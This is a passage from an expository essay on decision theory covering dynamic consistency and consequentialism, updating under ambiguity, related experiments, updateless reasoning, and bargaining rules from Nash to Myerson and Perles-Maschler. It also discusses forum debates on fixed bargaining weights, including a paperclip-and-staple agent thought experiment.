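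McClennen recommends the same behaviour as Machina, and Lotito treats the two proposals as substantially equivalent, but they describe different states of mind. Machina's man still wants to spin when he gets to the desk, whereas McClennen's man wants the cash and spins because he resolved to. McClennen defends resolve on practical grounds. He asks what a person gains by obeying the axioms of expected utility, and in the raffle the resolute man does better than the other two by the ranking all three started with. *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* also splits Hammond's premises into separate conditions, and the resolute chooser rejects only separability, the condition about dead branches.

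Resolve is harder in some cases than in others. Hammond's example in 1976 was a man deciding whether to try an addictive drug. He would most like to take it for a while and then stop, but once addicted he will prefer to go on. A sophisticated chooser therefore never starts, while a resolute one starts and then stops, though few people would advise anyone to count on stopping. McClennen's advice is more believable at the raffle desk, where the man only has to overcome a taste for certainty.

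Both proposals drop consequentialism, so Hammond's theorem does not apply to them and they do not show a mistake in it. A defender of Hammond can accept all their claims about the raffle and still think that a person should ignore branches that can no longer be reached.

### When the odds are unknown

The same dispute arises over Ellsberg's urn, where the agent does not know the probabilities. *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff 2007) uses an urn with 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow in unknown proportions. A cautious agent considers every probability of red from 1/4 to 5/12, with black fixed at 1/3 and yellow making up the rest, and rates each bet by its lowest expected payoff. One ball is drawn, and she will hear whether it is yellow. If it is not, she can bet on black or on red, and a winning bet pays 1. Her ratings before the news depend on what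 she gets if the ball is yellow.

| | Plan to bet on black | Plan to bet on red |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow pays 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Yellow pays 1 | 7/12 | 2/3 |

So she plans to bet on black if yellow pays nothing, and on red if yellow pays 1. She then learns that the ball is not yellow. If she conditions each of her priors separately, the probability of black lies between 4/9 and 4/7. A bet on black is then worth at least 4/9 and a bet on red at least 3/7, so she bets on black whatever yellow would have paid, which goes against her plan for the case where yellow pays 1.

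Hanany and Klibanoff keep her consistent by having her update only some of her priors. If yellow paid nothing, she can keep the priors that now give black a probability of at least 1/2, and she bets on black. If yellow paid 1, she can keep those that now give black a probability of at most 1/2, and she bets on red.

Settling on a probability of exactly 1/2 for black in both cases doesn't avoid the problem once the example includes a hedge that pays 19/36 if the ball is either black or red. Before the news, the hedge is worse than her planned bet in both cases. After the news, with black at 1/2, either bet is worth only 18/36, so she would switch to the hedge. To stick to her plans, she must put black at 19/36 or more in one case and at 17/36 or less in the other, and no single set of odds allows both.

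Two people with the same priors and the same news can therefore end up with different odds on the same ball, because one of them would have won something if it had been yellow. Hanany and Klibanoff accept this and place their rule in the tradition of Machina and McClennen. But odds that depend on winnings the news has ruled out may not be beliefs about the ball, and look more like a record of what the agent planned to do.

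Siniscalchi (2010), in *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity*, keeps consequentialism and studies the sophisticated chooser, who correctly predicts her own later choices, though nobody can observe these predictions. Economists have usually described her as several selves playing a game against one another. Siniscalchi instead has a single agent rank whole decision trees at the start, including trees with some options removed.

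In his example, an urn contains 30 amber balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportions. If the ball drawn is green, the agent gets 1 whatever she does. She can take a safe deal that pays 1/2 if the ball is amber or blue, or she can wait to hear whether it is green and, if it is not, bet on amber or on blue to win 1. She judges each plan by its lowest expected payoff, which at the start is 2/3 for waiting and then betting on blue, 1/2 for the safe deal, and 1/3 for waiting and then betting on amber. But after hearing "not green" she would bet on amber, since there may be no blue balls.

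Suppose she is indifferent between waiting with both colours available and waiting with only amber available, and ranks both below waiting with only blue available. She would like to commit to betting on blue, yet she sees no benefit in having blue available alongside amber. If she predicts her own behaviour correctly, she will bet on amber when both colours are available. An observer can therefore infer her later preference from her earlier ones. Siniscalchi proves that, under suitable assumptions, an agent's initial ranking of decision trees determines both her later preferences and the plan a sophisticated chooser will follow, whatever rule she uses to update.

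His result makes sophistication precise, but a sophisticated agent still does worse than a resolute one. She takes the safe deal, worth 1/2 to her, while a resolute agent would wait and bet on blue, a prospect worth 2/3.

Hill thinks the choice between the premises is unnecessary, because the usual tree may leave out events the agent considers possible. His example is an investor in a company testing a new drug. The standard argument assumes that she expects to learn only whether the drug performs badly. But she might think that the company could publish the full results, say whether the drug performs well, or say nothing. Her early choice is then a plan for several situations, and she may prefer one position in some of them and another in the rest. Whichever position she chose at the start is the one she prefers in at least one situation, and Hill argues that dynamic consistency requires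 no more than that.

He also considers an investor who expects exactly the reports in the theorist's tree. He proves that if she is dynamically consistent, her beliefs must have the special form Epstein and Schneider identified, and she will not have Ellsberg's preferences in the first place.

Hill's point applies well to investors, who seldom know what news is coming. It applies less well to the raffle, where the organisers can print every stage and probability on the ticket. And if someone with Ellsberg's preferences comes to accept the theorist's tree, Hill's result seems to imply that she must change those preferences before any ball is drawn, which is close to what Hammond wanted.

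### Which premise people give up in practice

Dominiak, Duersch and Lefort (2012), in *A dynamic Ellsberg urn experiment*, found that more people act in line with consequentialism than with dynamic consistency. The working-paper version, Dominiak, Dürsch and Lefort (2009), *A Dynamic Ellsberg Urn Experiment*, gives the following design and figures. The researchers showed 90 people in Mannheim a bucket of 30 table tennis balls, 10 of them yellow and the other 20 blue or green in unknown proportions. Each person answered four questions, with €4 at stake on each:

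1. Would you rather bet on "yellow or green" or on "blue or green"?
2. Would you rather bet on yellow or on blue?
3. Which bet in question 1 would you prefer if you learned that the ball was not green?
4. Which bet in question 2 would you prefer if you learned that the ball was not green?

For the last two questions, the researchers drew again whenever a green ball came up. The subjects also rated how strongly they liked each of their choices. The researchers excluded six people who gave a rating of zero, treating them as indifferent.

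Of the other 84 subjects, 46 preferred known odds in both of the first two questions, so they could not satisfy both premises. With their answers to the last two questions, 35 of them satisfied only consequentialism, 6 satisfied only dynamic consistency, and 5 satisfied neither. Of all 84, 77% satisfied consequentialism and 32% satisfied dynamic consistency.

The design accounts for part of this gap, since a person answering at random would satisfy consequentialism half the time and dynamic consistency only a quarter of the time. It does not account for all of it, because among the 52 people who either avoided or sought out unknown odds, 79% satisfied consequentialism and only 12% satisfied dynamic consistency, which is below the 25% expected from random answers.

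A weakness of the experiment is that the subjects only imagined hearing the news. In *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity* (2020), Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues gave 157 people in Rotterdam real news. Their bag held 200 numbered cards, 66 red and 134 blue or yellow in unknown proportions, with as many odd as even numbers in each colour. The subjects bet on the colour of a card drawn from the bag, naming one colour in case its number was odd and one in case it was even. Naming blue for odd and yellow for even wins on 67 cards whatever the mixture, one more than naming red for both. The researchers then announced whether the number was odd or even and let the subjects choose again.

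Someone who named blue for odd loses her hedge when she hears "odd", because the number of odd blue cards is unknown. If she is dynamically consistent, she stays with blue, but if she is a consequentialist who dislikes unknown probabilities, she switches to red. About a third of the subjects disliked unknown probabilities, and most of them satisfied consequentialism and violated dynamic consistency. Violations of dynamic consistency were about twice as common as violations of consequentialism. Overall, 73% of subjects satisfied consequentialism, and Bleichrodt and colleagues say the 2012 article has the same figure.

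These results count against McClennen's theory as a description of how people behave, at least when a few euros are at stake. But he claimed that people would do better if they were resolute, which neither experiment tested.

### Free information

The market organiser's best policy was worth 70 to her with the forecast. Without it, her best choice would have been the field, worth 60. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that this was no accident: if an agent maximises expected utility and updates by conditioning, free information never lowers the expected utility of her decision. For each possible piece of news e, let P(e) be its probability and EU(A given e) the expected utility of act A after she hears it. Then

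the sum over e of P(e) × [the largest EU(A given e)] ≥ the largest value, over acts A, of the sum over e of P(e) × EU(A given e).

The left side is what she expects if she hears the news before choosing, and the right side is what she expects if she chooses without it. Whatever the news, she can still do what she would have done without it, so she never expects to do worse by hearing it, and she expects to do better if some news would lead her to a better act.

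Hanany and Klibanoff's cautious agent has no such guarantee if she conditions each prior separately. When yellow pays 1 on either bet, she values a bet on red at 2/3 if she will get no news. If she first hears whether the ball is yellow, she will end up betting on black, which she values at only 7/12 before hearing the news. So she would give up as much as 1/12 to avoid free information.

One half of dynamic consistency concerns pairs of bets that pay the same unless a certain event occurs. If the agent weakly prefers one of the bets after learning that the event has occurred, she must already have weakly preferred it before. Galanis (2021), in *Dynamic consistency, valuable information and subjective beliefs*, proves that, for a broad class of preferences over bets for money, an agent meets this requirement if and only if she never prefers less information to more. Agents who dislike unknown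 odds can still satisfy a weaker condition, under which they prefer some mixture of the informed and uninformed choices to the uninformed choice alone.

Siniscalchi notes that a sophisticated chooser may refuse free information because doing so also limits what she can do later, as the ropes did for Ulysses. Hill argues that an agent turns information down only when getting it would spoil other information she was expecting, in which case it was never really free. A resolute agent needs neither defence of refusing information, since she can learn it and still carry out her plan.

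An agent who maximises expected utility can also have reason to avoid news if she is playing against Omega. Suppose she hears about the game before the toss and can agree at that point to pay $100 on tails. Agreeing is worth $4,950 to her. If she hears the result first, she will refuse to pay on tails, and Omega will predict this and give her nothing on heads. Good's proof does not cover this case because her payoff on heads depends on what she would do after hearing "tails".

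### Keeping the plan and dropping consequentialism

Someone who pays Omega can still rank policies by ordinary expected utility, without any special taste for certainty or fear of unknown odds. But he does not condition on the toss, so by Ghirardato's theorem he has to reject one of its axioms. In the 2009 post *Why (and why not) Bayesian Updating?*, Wei Dai concluded that such an updateless agent keeps dynamic consistency and gives up consequentialism.

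He therefore sides with McClennen, but he departs from the standard theory much less often than the man in the raffle does. In any decision tree of the kind Hammond considers, such as the market organiser's, an updateless expected-utility maximiser can act exactly like one who updates.

Ghirardato's theorem, like Hammond's, does not strictly cover Omega's game. Dai's reading identifies the principle that the payer rejects, but it does not show that rejecting it is wrong.

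### Whether a later self owes anything to an earlier one

The philosopher Brian Hedden rejects an assumption shared by all the replies so far, that there is something wrong with making a plan and then dropping it for no new reason. His view, called time-slice rationality, is that what it is rational for a person to do at a given moment depends only on that person's situation at that moment. DiGiovanni uses the idea to argue against updateless decision theory. On this argument, you today and you tomorrow may share values, but you have different evidence and so are different decision-makers. Tomorrow's you has to consider today's you only as you would consider another person you may need to coordinate with. If the two of you together end up worse off than necessary, each may still have chosen rationally, since neither was choosing the whole sequence of actions.

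DiGiovanni's main example is a game with two transparent boxes. One contains a small sum, and the other contains $1 million if a reliable predictor expected you to take only that box. Before seeing the boxes, you would like to be someone who takes one box. But once you can see the million, leaving the small sum behind gains you nothing. A defender of one-boxing may say that you are choosing a policy, and that one-boxing earns the most. DiGiovanni replies that it earns the most only from the point of view of someone who does not yet know what is in the boxes, and you do know. Insisting on that earlier point of view assumes that updatelessness is right.

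The most forceful reply starts from what people would pay to control their later selves. The sophisticated man in the raffle accepts a smaller prize, 3,900 instead of 4,000, to stay away from the desk. DiGiovanni quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on a similar case of Derek Parfit's, in which you are stranded in a desert and a driver will take you to the city only if he predicts you will pay him once you arrive. If you could rig a bomb to blow off your arm unless you paid, you would want to. Carlsmith asks why you should not just pay without the bomb.

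DiGiovanni answers with another case. Your mother, who values your survival as much as you do, meets you and the driver in the city. The driver, who is frail and harmless, demands that she burn $5. She has no reason to do it, and DiGiovanni thinks you have no reason to pay either, now that you are safely in the city. But the driver never made a prediction about your mother. If he had agreed to take you only because he expected her to burn the money, people who think you should pay would probably think she should burn it. DiGiovanni could still reply that the ride is over either way.

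The two sides are closer than they seem. DiGiovanni agrees that you should bind your later self if you really can, and even that it might be reasonable to talk yourself into updatelessness beforehand. He objects that people mistake intentions for commitments. A person who merely intends to take one box can still take both when the time comes, so she may be giving up money for a commitment she never made. For McClennen's resolute chooser, an intention is enough to settle the later choice, and whether many people are like this is partly a question for psychologists.

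The argument from binding also requires an earlier self who would have wanted to bind the later one. The hitchhiker and the man in the raffle both have one. Nesov's player never had the chance to bind themselves, so a defender of paying has to say either that the player should have adopted a general policy of honouring deals they would have accepted, or that the wishes they would have had are enough. DiGiovanni makes a similar objection to updatelessness about logical facts and about one's own existence, since nobody was ever in a position to wonder, before existing, whether they would exist.

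The time-slice view has its own drawback, which is that it gives up one of the main arguments for conditioning. On this view, an agent who updates in some other way cannot be criticized merely for departing from her own plans. Its defenders can still say that her evidence supports only the conditioned probability, but they then need an account of evidence to make the case for conditioning.

None of this would release Ben from his agreement about the boat if Ann can enforce it. A contract that a court will uphold binds a later self, so DiGiovanni can accept that Ben was right to sign it and must now hand over the boat. If nobody can enforce the agreement, Ben has to decide whether his promise to Ann alone gives him a reason to keep to terms he would no longer accept.

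## Bargained weights from 1950 to 2012: fixed before or after learning

Ann and Ben's deal over the boat was simple because only one of them could have it. Most bargains allow several agreements that would suit both parties, so they need a way to choose among them. John Nash proposed a method in 1950 that is still the standard, but the agreement it selects can change when the parties learn something. We assume throughout that the parties share their beliefs, since people who disagree about the odds will also want to bet against each other.

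### Nash's solution

Suppose Ann and Ben inherit a plot of land that neither may use without the other's consent. Ann wants to grow vines and Ben wants to keep sheep. They can divide the plot in any proportion, but neither has money to pay the other. If the soil is chalk, the whole plot is worth 4 to Ann and 1 to Ben. If it is clay, the plot is worth 1 to Ann and 4 to Ben. The value of a share is proportional to its size. Game A is the bargain over chalk, and game B is the bargain over clay.

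If they fail to agree, the land stands empty and each gets 0. Economists call this outcome the disagreement point. The Nash bargaining solution is the agreement that maximises

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂),

where u₁ and u₂ are the parties' utilities under the agreement and d₁ and d₂ are their utilities at the disagreement point. In game A, if Ann takes a share s of the land, she gains 4s and Ben gains 1 − s. The product 4s(1 − s) is largest when s is one half, so they split the land equally, which is worth 2 to Ann and 0.5 to Ben.

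Nash derived the formula from a few conditions on how a bargain should come out. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake* lists most of them. The agreement must be Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agreement would be better for one party without being worse for the other. Parties in identical positions must gain equally. The result must not depend on the zero point or units of each party's utility. If we multiply all Ann's utilities by ten, every product grows tenfold and the same agreement still has the largest product. Nash also required that removing agreements the parties would not have chosen leaves the result unchanged, a condition known as independence of irrelevant alternatives. His rule is the only one that meets all these conditions, and using it does not require deciding whether a unit of Ann's utility matters as much as a unit of Ben's.

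The disagreement point strongly affects the split. If the law let Ann use a quarter of the chalk plot without asking Ben, she would have 1 even if the talks failed. The product would then be (4s − 1)(1 − s), and she would get five eighths of the land.

Kibris (2008) distinguishes reading a rule like this as a description of what real negotiators do, as Nash read his, from reading it as advice of the kind an arbitrator gives. The difference matters once the parties expect news, because an arbitrator can impose a final settlement early, whereas Ann and Ben may keep bargaining as long as either sees something to gain.

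### Where the weights come from

Each possible agreement is a point on a graph, with Ann's expected utility on the horizontal axis and Ben's on the vertical axis. Ann and Ben can also agree to choose between any two agreements by tossing a coin of any bias, so every point on the straight line between two available points is available too. The available points therefore form a convex region, and the Pareto optimal ones make up its upper right-hand edge, called the frontier.

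Pick any point P on the frontier. No available point is better for both parties, so the available region does not overlap the region of points above and to the right of P. Both regions are convex, so we can draw a straight line through P that separates them. The line cannot slope upwards, or it would cut through the region of improvements. All the points on a line that slopes downwards have the same value of

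w₁u₁ + w₂u₂

for some pair of weights w₁ and w₂, neither of them negative. Every available point lies on the line or on the lower side of it, so none has a larger weighted sum than P. Every Pareto optimal agreement therefore maximises some weighted sum of the parties' utilities. The frontier of game A is itself a straight line, running from (4, 0) to (0, 1), and all its points satisfy u₁ + 4u₂ = 4. The weights there are 1 for Ann and 4 for Ben.

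The economist John Harsanyi had derived weighted sums in a different way in 1955. He assumed that each person obeys the axioms of expected utility, that the group as a whole obeys them too, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are. The last assumption implies that the group's utility for a lottery depends only on its members' utilities for it. For the group and for each member, the utility of a mixture of two lotteries is the average of the two lotteries' utilities, weighted by the probabilities of the mixture, so the dependence must be linear.

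Critics have mostly attacked the assumption about the group. A parent with one old car and two children might not mind which child gets it, yet prefer tossing a coin to picking one. Harsanyi's group cannot have that preference, because it must consider a mixture of two equally good options just as good as either. But if the parent does toss a coin, the child who loses can point out that handing the car over now is again worse than tossing a coin, and ask for another toss.

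Weights do not always determine what to do. In game A, with weights of 1 and 4, every division of the land gives a weighted total of 4, so an equal split does as well as giving everything to Ann. If Ben's weight is slightly smaller, Ann gets the whole plot, and if it is slightly larger, Ben does. Where the frontier is flat, one pair of weights therefore allows many agreements. At a corner, many pairs of weights lead to the same agreement.

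Some Pareto optimal points can be reached only by giving someone a weight of zero. If the frontier is a quarter of a circle, the agreement is at Ann's best point only when Ben's weight is zero, because any positive weight for Ben would move it along the curve. Kenneth Arrow, Edward Barankin and David Blackwell proved in 1953 that positive weights can still get as close as we like to every Pareto optimal point.

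Nash's solution determines a weight for each party's utility that is inversely proportional to that party's gain, because where the product of the gains is largest, a small change that adds one per cent to Ann's gain takes at least one per cent from Ben's. In game A the gains are 2 and 0.5, so the weights are 1/2 and 2, a ratio of 1:4, which agrees with the geometry.

### Before and after the soil survey

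Now suppose that Ann and Ben do not know whether the soil they have inherited is chalk or clay. The two are equally likely, and a surveyor will tell them tomorrow which it is. They can bargain today or wait for the survey. Ann's utility comes first in each pair of numbers.

| | Chalk (game A) | Clay (game B) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargain after the survey | (2, 0.5) | (0.5, 2) | (1.25, 1.25) |
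| Bargain before the survey | (4, 0) | (0, 4) | (2, 2) |

If they wait, they split the land equally whatever the surveyor finds. If they bargain today, they can write a contract with a clause for each kind of soil. Let a be Ann's share on chalk and b her share on clay. Her expected utility is (4a + b)/2 and Ben's is ((1 − a) + 4(1 − b))/2, and together these come to

(5 + 3a − 3b)/2.

The total is at most 4, and reaches 4 only if a is 1 and b is 0. Two numbers that add up to no more than 4 have a product of at most 4. The contract that gives Ann all the chalk and Ben all the clay reaches that maximum product, with 2 for each, so it is the Nash solution to today's problem.

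Ann and Ben both do better by bargaining early, because each can give up land where it is worth little to them in return for land where it is worth a lot. Once the surveyor has reported, only one kind of land is left to divide. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that welfare economists apply the Pareto principle either ex ante, to what people prefer before an uncertainty is resolved, or ex post, to what they prefer afterwards. The equal split is Pareto optimal ex post, since on chalk nobody can help Ben without hurting Ann, but it is not Pareto optimal ex ante, because both would swap it for the contract.

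Ann and Ben gain equally under the contract, so its weights are 1:1. When the surveyor reports chalk and they apply Nash's rule again, the weights become 1:4. After a report of clay, they would have become 4:1. The contract is at a corner of today's frontier, so any fixed ratio between 4:1 and 1:4 would support it, but no single ratio supports an equal split on both kinds of soil. Even if ties count as support, an equal split requires 1:4 on chalk and 4:1 on clay.

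Suppose they sign and the soil turns out to be chalk. Ben now has nothing and wants to reopen the deal, because a fresh bargain would give him half the land. Ann wants to keep the deal, because she would lose 2 in a fresh bargain. If the soil had been clay, Ann would have wanted to reopen the deal and Ben to keep it. Ben has to appeal to Nash's rule itself and not just to the new weights, because at 1:4 giving Ann the whole plot still ties for the best outcome.

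Ben's preferences have not changed: he would always have preferred a contract that gave him everything on clay and half of the land on chalk. Ann would not have signed it, because it would have been worth only 1 to her and she could get 1.25 by waiting. Ann and Ben are each dynamically consistent, but their joint rule is inconsistent if it applies Nash's solution afresh to whatever problem they face at the moment. A pair that fixes its weights at 1:1 behaves like a single expected-utility maximiser whose utility is the sum of theirs, and such an agent stays consistent when it updates by conditioning.

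Free information can also hurt the pair, although by Good's theorem it cannot hurt a single agent in an ordinary decision tree. Ann and Ben would each give up as much as 0.75 to keep the surveyor away until they have signed. Similarly, neighbours who might lose their houses to a flood can insure one another by agreeing to share the losses, but only before they know whose house the water will reach.

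They also need someone to enforce the contract. If either can withdraw consent after the survey, and both foresee this, signing is pointless and each can expect only 1.25. They are then like the sophisticated man in the raffle, who settled for a smaller prize because he knew what he would do at the desk. The arithmetic would be the same if a digit of pi decided which game they were playing, though Ben would then also have the complaint he made about the boat.

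### Myerson's theorems

Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, asked which rules for group choice give the same result regardless of when the group applies them. Such a rule picks one outcome from the set of utilities available to the group. If two problems S and T are equally likely, the group can wait until it knows which one it faces and apply the rule to that problem, or apply the rule now to the combined problem, in which each option is a plan for both.

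Linearity requires the two methods to give everyone the same expected utility. Concavity, a weaker condition, requires only that nobody does worse when the group decides early. Myerson's first theorem is that a Pareto optimal rule satisfying linearity must be utilitarian, meaning it maximises a weighted sum of utilities with the same weights in every problem.

The soil survey illustrates why. If a rule uses one pair of weights for chalk and another for clay, the average of its two choices will usually fall short of the frontier of the combined problem, as (1.25, 1.25) falls short of (2, 2). A Pareto optimal rule applied early would pick a point on that frontier, so the two methods would disagree. Fixed weights of 1:1 give Ann the chalk and Ben the clay in either case.

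Myerson's second theorem replaces linearity with concavity and adds Nash's independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under these conditions, the rule must be either utilitarian or egalitarian. An egalitarian rule gives everyone equal gains, measured on some fixed scale for each person. If Ann and Ben followed such a rule before the survey, they would sign the contract and get 2 each. If they followed it after the survey, they would divide either kind of land so that each got 0.8. Both gain from deciding early, so this case satisfies concavity but not linearity.

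Nash's rule is neither utilitarian nor egalitarian, yet it is Pareto optimal and independent of irrelevant alternatives. By the second theorem, somebody must therefore sometimes lose by bargaining early under it. Ann and Ben both gain in the case of the survey, but one of them loses with a different pair of games. In game C they divide a barn that is worth 2 to either of them. In game D they can take or leave a joint project that brings Ann 3 and Ben 1. The games are equally likely, and both get nothing if they fail to agree.

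| | Game C | Game D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash's rule after learning | (1, 1) | (3, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Nash's rule before learning | (0, 2) | (3, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) |

If they bargain early, Nash's rule gives Ben the whole barn to make up for Ann's larger share of the project, so Ann would rather wait. A party to a Nash bargain may therefore have no reason to welcome the advice to bargain before learning, even though the early agreement is always Pareto optimal ex ante.

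Both rules in Myerson's second theorem need a fixed rate of exchange between Ann's utility and Ben's, which Nash's rule was designed to avoid. Anyone who wants independence of irrelevant alternatives and a guarantee that nobody loses by settling early has to specify how much one person's gain counts against another's.

### Perles and Maschler's solution

Also in 1981, the mathematicians Micha Perles and Michael Maschler found a rule for two parties that gives this guarantee without a fixed rate of exchange. They kept Nash's conditions on Pareto optimality, symmetry and units, and added continuity. They replaced independence of irrelevant alternatives with superadditivity, which requires that when two bargains are combined, each party gets at least as much as the separate bargains would give them in total. Because the rule also does not depend on units, neither party expects to lose by bargaining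 before they know which of two games they will play.

Their solution is the point where two people would meet if they walked towards each other along the frontier, one from each end. As each walks, one party's utility rises and the other's falls. The walkers adjust their speeds so that the rate of the rise multiplied by the rate of the fall is always the same for both of them. On a straight frontier they meet in the middle, which gives (2, 0.5) in game A, the same as Nash's rule.

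Before the survey, the frontier has two straight stretches that meet at a corner, (2, 2). From (2.5, 0) to the corner, Ann gives up 0.5 and Ben gains 2. From (0, 2.5) to the corner, Ben gives up 0.5 and Ann gains 2. The product of loss and gain is the same on both stretches, so the walkers meet at the corner, where each party gets 2. In the games with the barn and the project, the only part of the combined frontier where one party's gain is the other's loss runs from (2.5, 0.5) to (1.5, 1.5). Its midpoint is (2, 1), which is what Ann and Ben would expect from waiting, so Ann no longer has a reason to wait.

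By Myerson's second theorem, such a rule must violate independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose Ann can use at most half the barn in game C. An equal split is still possible, and Nash's rule still chooses it. Perles and Maschler's walkers now start from (1, 1) and (0, 2) and meet at (0.5, 1.5), so Ann loses half her share because she can no longer get more than half the barn. Whether that is unfair depends on whether one thinks the most a party could have got should affect what it gets. Perles later proved that no rule meets all the conditions when there are three parties.

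Superadditivity gives people a reason to sign a contract early, but not to leave it alone afterwards. If Ann and Ben used this rule again after a report of chalk, Ben would get half the land, as he would under Nash's rule. Among Pareto optimal rules, only those with fixed weights and a fixed way of breaking ties give the same result whether people decide early or late.

### An aircraft carrier

Stuart Armstrong's *If you don't know the name of the game* (2010), a forum post, makes a similar case with an example. You and I can split €4 as one and three, two and two, or three and one. Alternatively, you can get an aircraft carrier and I get nothing. Armstrong first applies Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky's 1975 rule, which gives each party the same fraction of the best it could have hoped for. Under this rule, you get a 50% chance of the carrier and I get a 50% chance of €3.

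Now suppose we do not yet know which of us will have the option of taking the carrier. If we apply the same rule once we find out, each of us can expect a quarter of a carrier and 75 cents. If we agree beforehand that whoever has the option takes it, each of us can expect half a carrier. Armstrong concludes that both this bargaining rule and Nash's are "strictly inferior" when the parties are unsure which game they will play, or when they will play several independent games.

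He then proves that a way of bargaining is Pareto optimal across a set of possible games if it maximises U₁ + μU₂ in every game, with the same positive μ each time. If another set of agreements were better on average for both parties, it would have a higher average value of U₁ + μU₂. This is impossible, because the original agreements already maximise that sum in each game.

Conversely, if an outcome is Pareto optimal across the games, the same μ must work in every game. The geometry of the frontier implies that any such outcome maximises the average of U₁ + μU₂ for some μ, which may now be zero or infinite. If the agreement in one game did not maximise that sum, replacing it with one that did and leaving the other games alone would raise the average above its maximum, which is impossible. Armstrong adds a rule for breaking ties, which the parties need if, for example, they are dividing €10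 and value every euro equally.

When the parties play several games in a row, he also requires that the value of winning one not depend on the result of another. If the first prize is a left shoe and the second is a right shoe, the winner of the first will want the second much more, so the parties cannot just add the values of the two games.

Armstrong said in the comments that he had not found the result in the literature, though he had not searched it fully. Myerson's first theorem is very close to it. One commenter thought the mathematics trivial and objected that the post had not found a fault in Nash's rule, since the best bargain depends on what the bargainers know and so naturally changes when they learn something. The same commenter described Armstrong's demand as one for dynamic consistency, which means choosing μ before the coin lands and keeping to it afterwards.

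The commenter then argued both for and against that demand. The argument for it was that the parties can use new information to pursue their original aims more effectively without using it to revise what they consider fair. The argument against it was that fairness is a practical device for getting people with different aims to cooperate, so if new information makes one of them unwilling to cooperate, they may as well strike a new bargain. Otherwise someone could be left with no reason to keep a deal except a promise from "his younger and more ignorant days".

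Armstrong replied to a different commenter that parties who change μ lose utility by doing so. That is true of a policy of changing it, since Ann and Ben each lose 0.75 by waiting. But once the soil has turned out to be chalk, Ann loses 2 and Ben gains 0.5 if they reopen the contract. Only someone who still gives weight to the possibility of clay, or who already counts their utilities equally, can call that change a loss to the pair.

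The theorem also leaves μ undetermined. Armstrong admits that each party will want the other's utility to count for as little as possible, so they have to bargain over μ. He also admits that this is a single bargain, with no later ones to balance it. He allows them to settle it by Nash's rule, by Kalai and Smorodinsky's, or by the value they both put on some common currency. The parties may therefore still use Nash's rule to set the weights, provided they use it only once.

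### Paperclips and staples

Benja Fallenstein, another writer on decision theory, made that proviso the centre of a reply to Armstrong in 2012. Fallenstein imagined an agent called Clippy that wants only paperclips and another called Staples that wants only staples. They give equal probability to two situations:

- Clippy controls the universe, which can hold either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples.
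- Staples controls the universe, which can hold either 10¹⁰ staples or 10²⁰ paperclips.

If each agent makes what it likes when it is in control, each can expect five billion (half of 10¹⁰) of its favourite object. If each makes what the other likes, each can expect half of 10²⁰, which is ten billion times as many. Applying Nash's rule to these starting beliefs gives the second arrangement, with weights of 1:1.

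Now suppose Clippy is in control and knows it. It can already have as many paperclips as the universe will hold, and Staples has nothing to offer it. If they bargain at this point, Clippy will still make paperclips, so a staple now counts for at most a ten-billionth of a paperclip. Armstrong argued, as Fallenstein understood him, that Nash's rule cannot be right because it is dynamically inconsistent in this way.

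Fallenstein disagreed, and called the case "simply a counterfactual mugging". What Clippy gets if Staples has control depends on what Clippy does if Clippy has control, just as the $10,000 on heads depends on what Nesov's player does on tails. Fallenstein wrote that the usual answer to such problems is to maximise expected utility according to one's prior. So the two agents should apply Nash's rule once, to the prior, and then carry out the result, which means Clippy should fill the universe with staples.

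A commenter on Armstrong's post had already compared the case to counterfactual mugging. Another had argued that two updateless agents could hand over the carrier even if they knew from the start whose it was, because they would give equal weight to the possibility that it was the other's. This reasoning extends the early bargain beyond contracts. Ben signed before the survey, and Ann can hold him to it, but Clippy and Staples may never have met while they were ignorant of who was in control, so their agreement may be only one that they would have made. Someone who refuses to pay Omega can therefore accept the case for the contract about the land and still reject Fallenstein's conclusion about Clippy. Even an updateless Clippy needs some reason to believe that Staples would have done the same, such as a reliable prediction, because otherwise making staples in this situation does not affect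 how many paperclips it gets in the other.

The answer also depends on the prior. Fallenstein expected Clippy to make paperclips if both agents had been nearly certain from the start that Clippy was in control. But with the numbers in the example, even if they had given Staples only one chance in a million of being in control, Nash's rule applied to the prior would have Clippy make only staples, because that small chance of 10²⁰ paperclips is worth far more to Clippy than 10¹⁰ paperclips. An agent that bargains from its prior needs to know which of its earlier states of belief to count as the prior, and two candidates may lead to opposite results.

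Fallenstein was not sure that Nash's rule was the right one to apply. The reply relied on the intuition that there should be some way to define each agent's bargaining power, and that the group would act consistently as long as those powers stayed fixed. The group would multiply each agent's utility by a non-negative factor based on that agent's power, then maximise the sum. Fallenstein conceded that this intuition had no worked-out proposal or careful justification behind it.

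Economists do have a standard measure of bargaining power, but it will not do the job. It raises each party's gain to a power before multiplying, so that the parties maximise

(u₁ − d₁)^β × (u₂ − d₂)^(1 − β),

with a larger β for a stronger first party. If Ann has a β of 0.6 and the soil is chalk, she gets 60% of the land instead of half. But the weights are then β divided by Ann's gain and 1 − β divided by Ben's, so they still move when the gains do. With Ann's β fixed at 0.6, the weights are 1:4 after a report of chalk and 4:1 after a report of clay, exactly as before. To keep the group consistent, the parties have to fix the weights themselves.

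### One person with several values

Nisan's *A fungibility theorem* (2013) applies the same geometry to a single person who cares about several things, such as her own welfare, her family's, the survival of civilisation, and the total welfare of all mammals. Nisan supposes that this person can measure each value with a number and wants more of each, other things being equal, but has no settled way to trade one against another.

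The theorem concerns a set of policies and a finite list of values v₁, …, vₙ, each of which gives every policy a number. For any two policies and any probability, there must be a third policy whose score on each value is the corresponding average of their scores. She can always make such a policy by choosing between the two at random. If a policy x is Pareto optimal with respect to the values, then there are non-negative constants c₁, …, cₙ, not all zero, such that x maximises

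c₁v₁ + … + cₙvₙ.

The ratio of two constants is the rate at which she trades one value for another, for example how many pounds an hour of her time is worth. *Proof of fungibility theorem* uses a separating hyperplane, which extends the straight line through P from two people to many values. The same appendix notes that the theorem does not guarantee that any policy is Pareto optimal.

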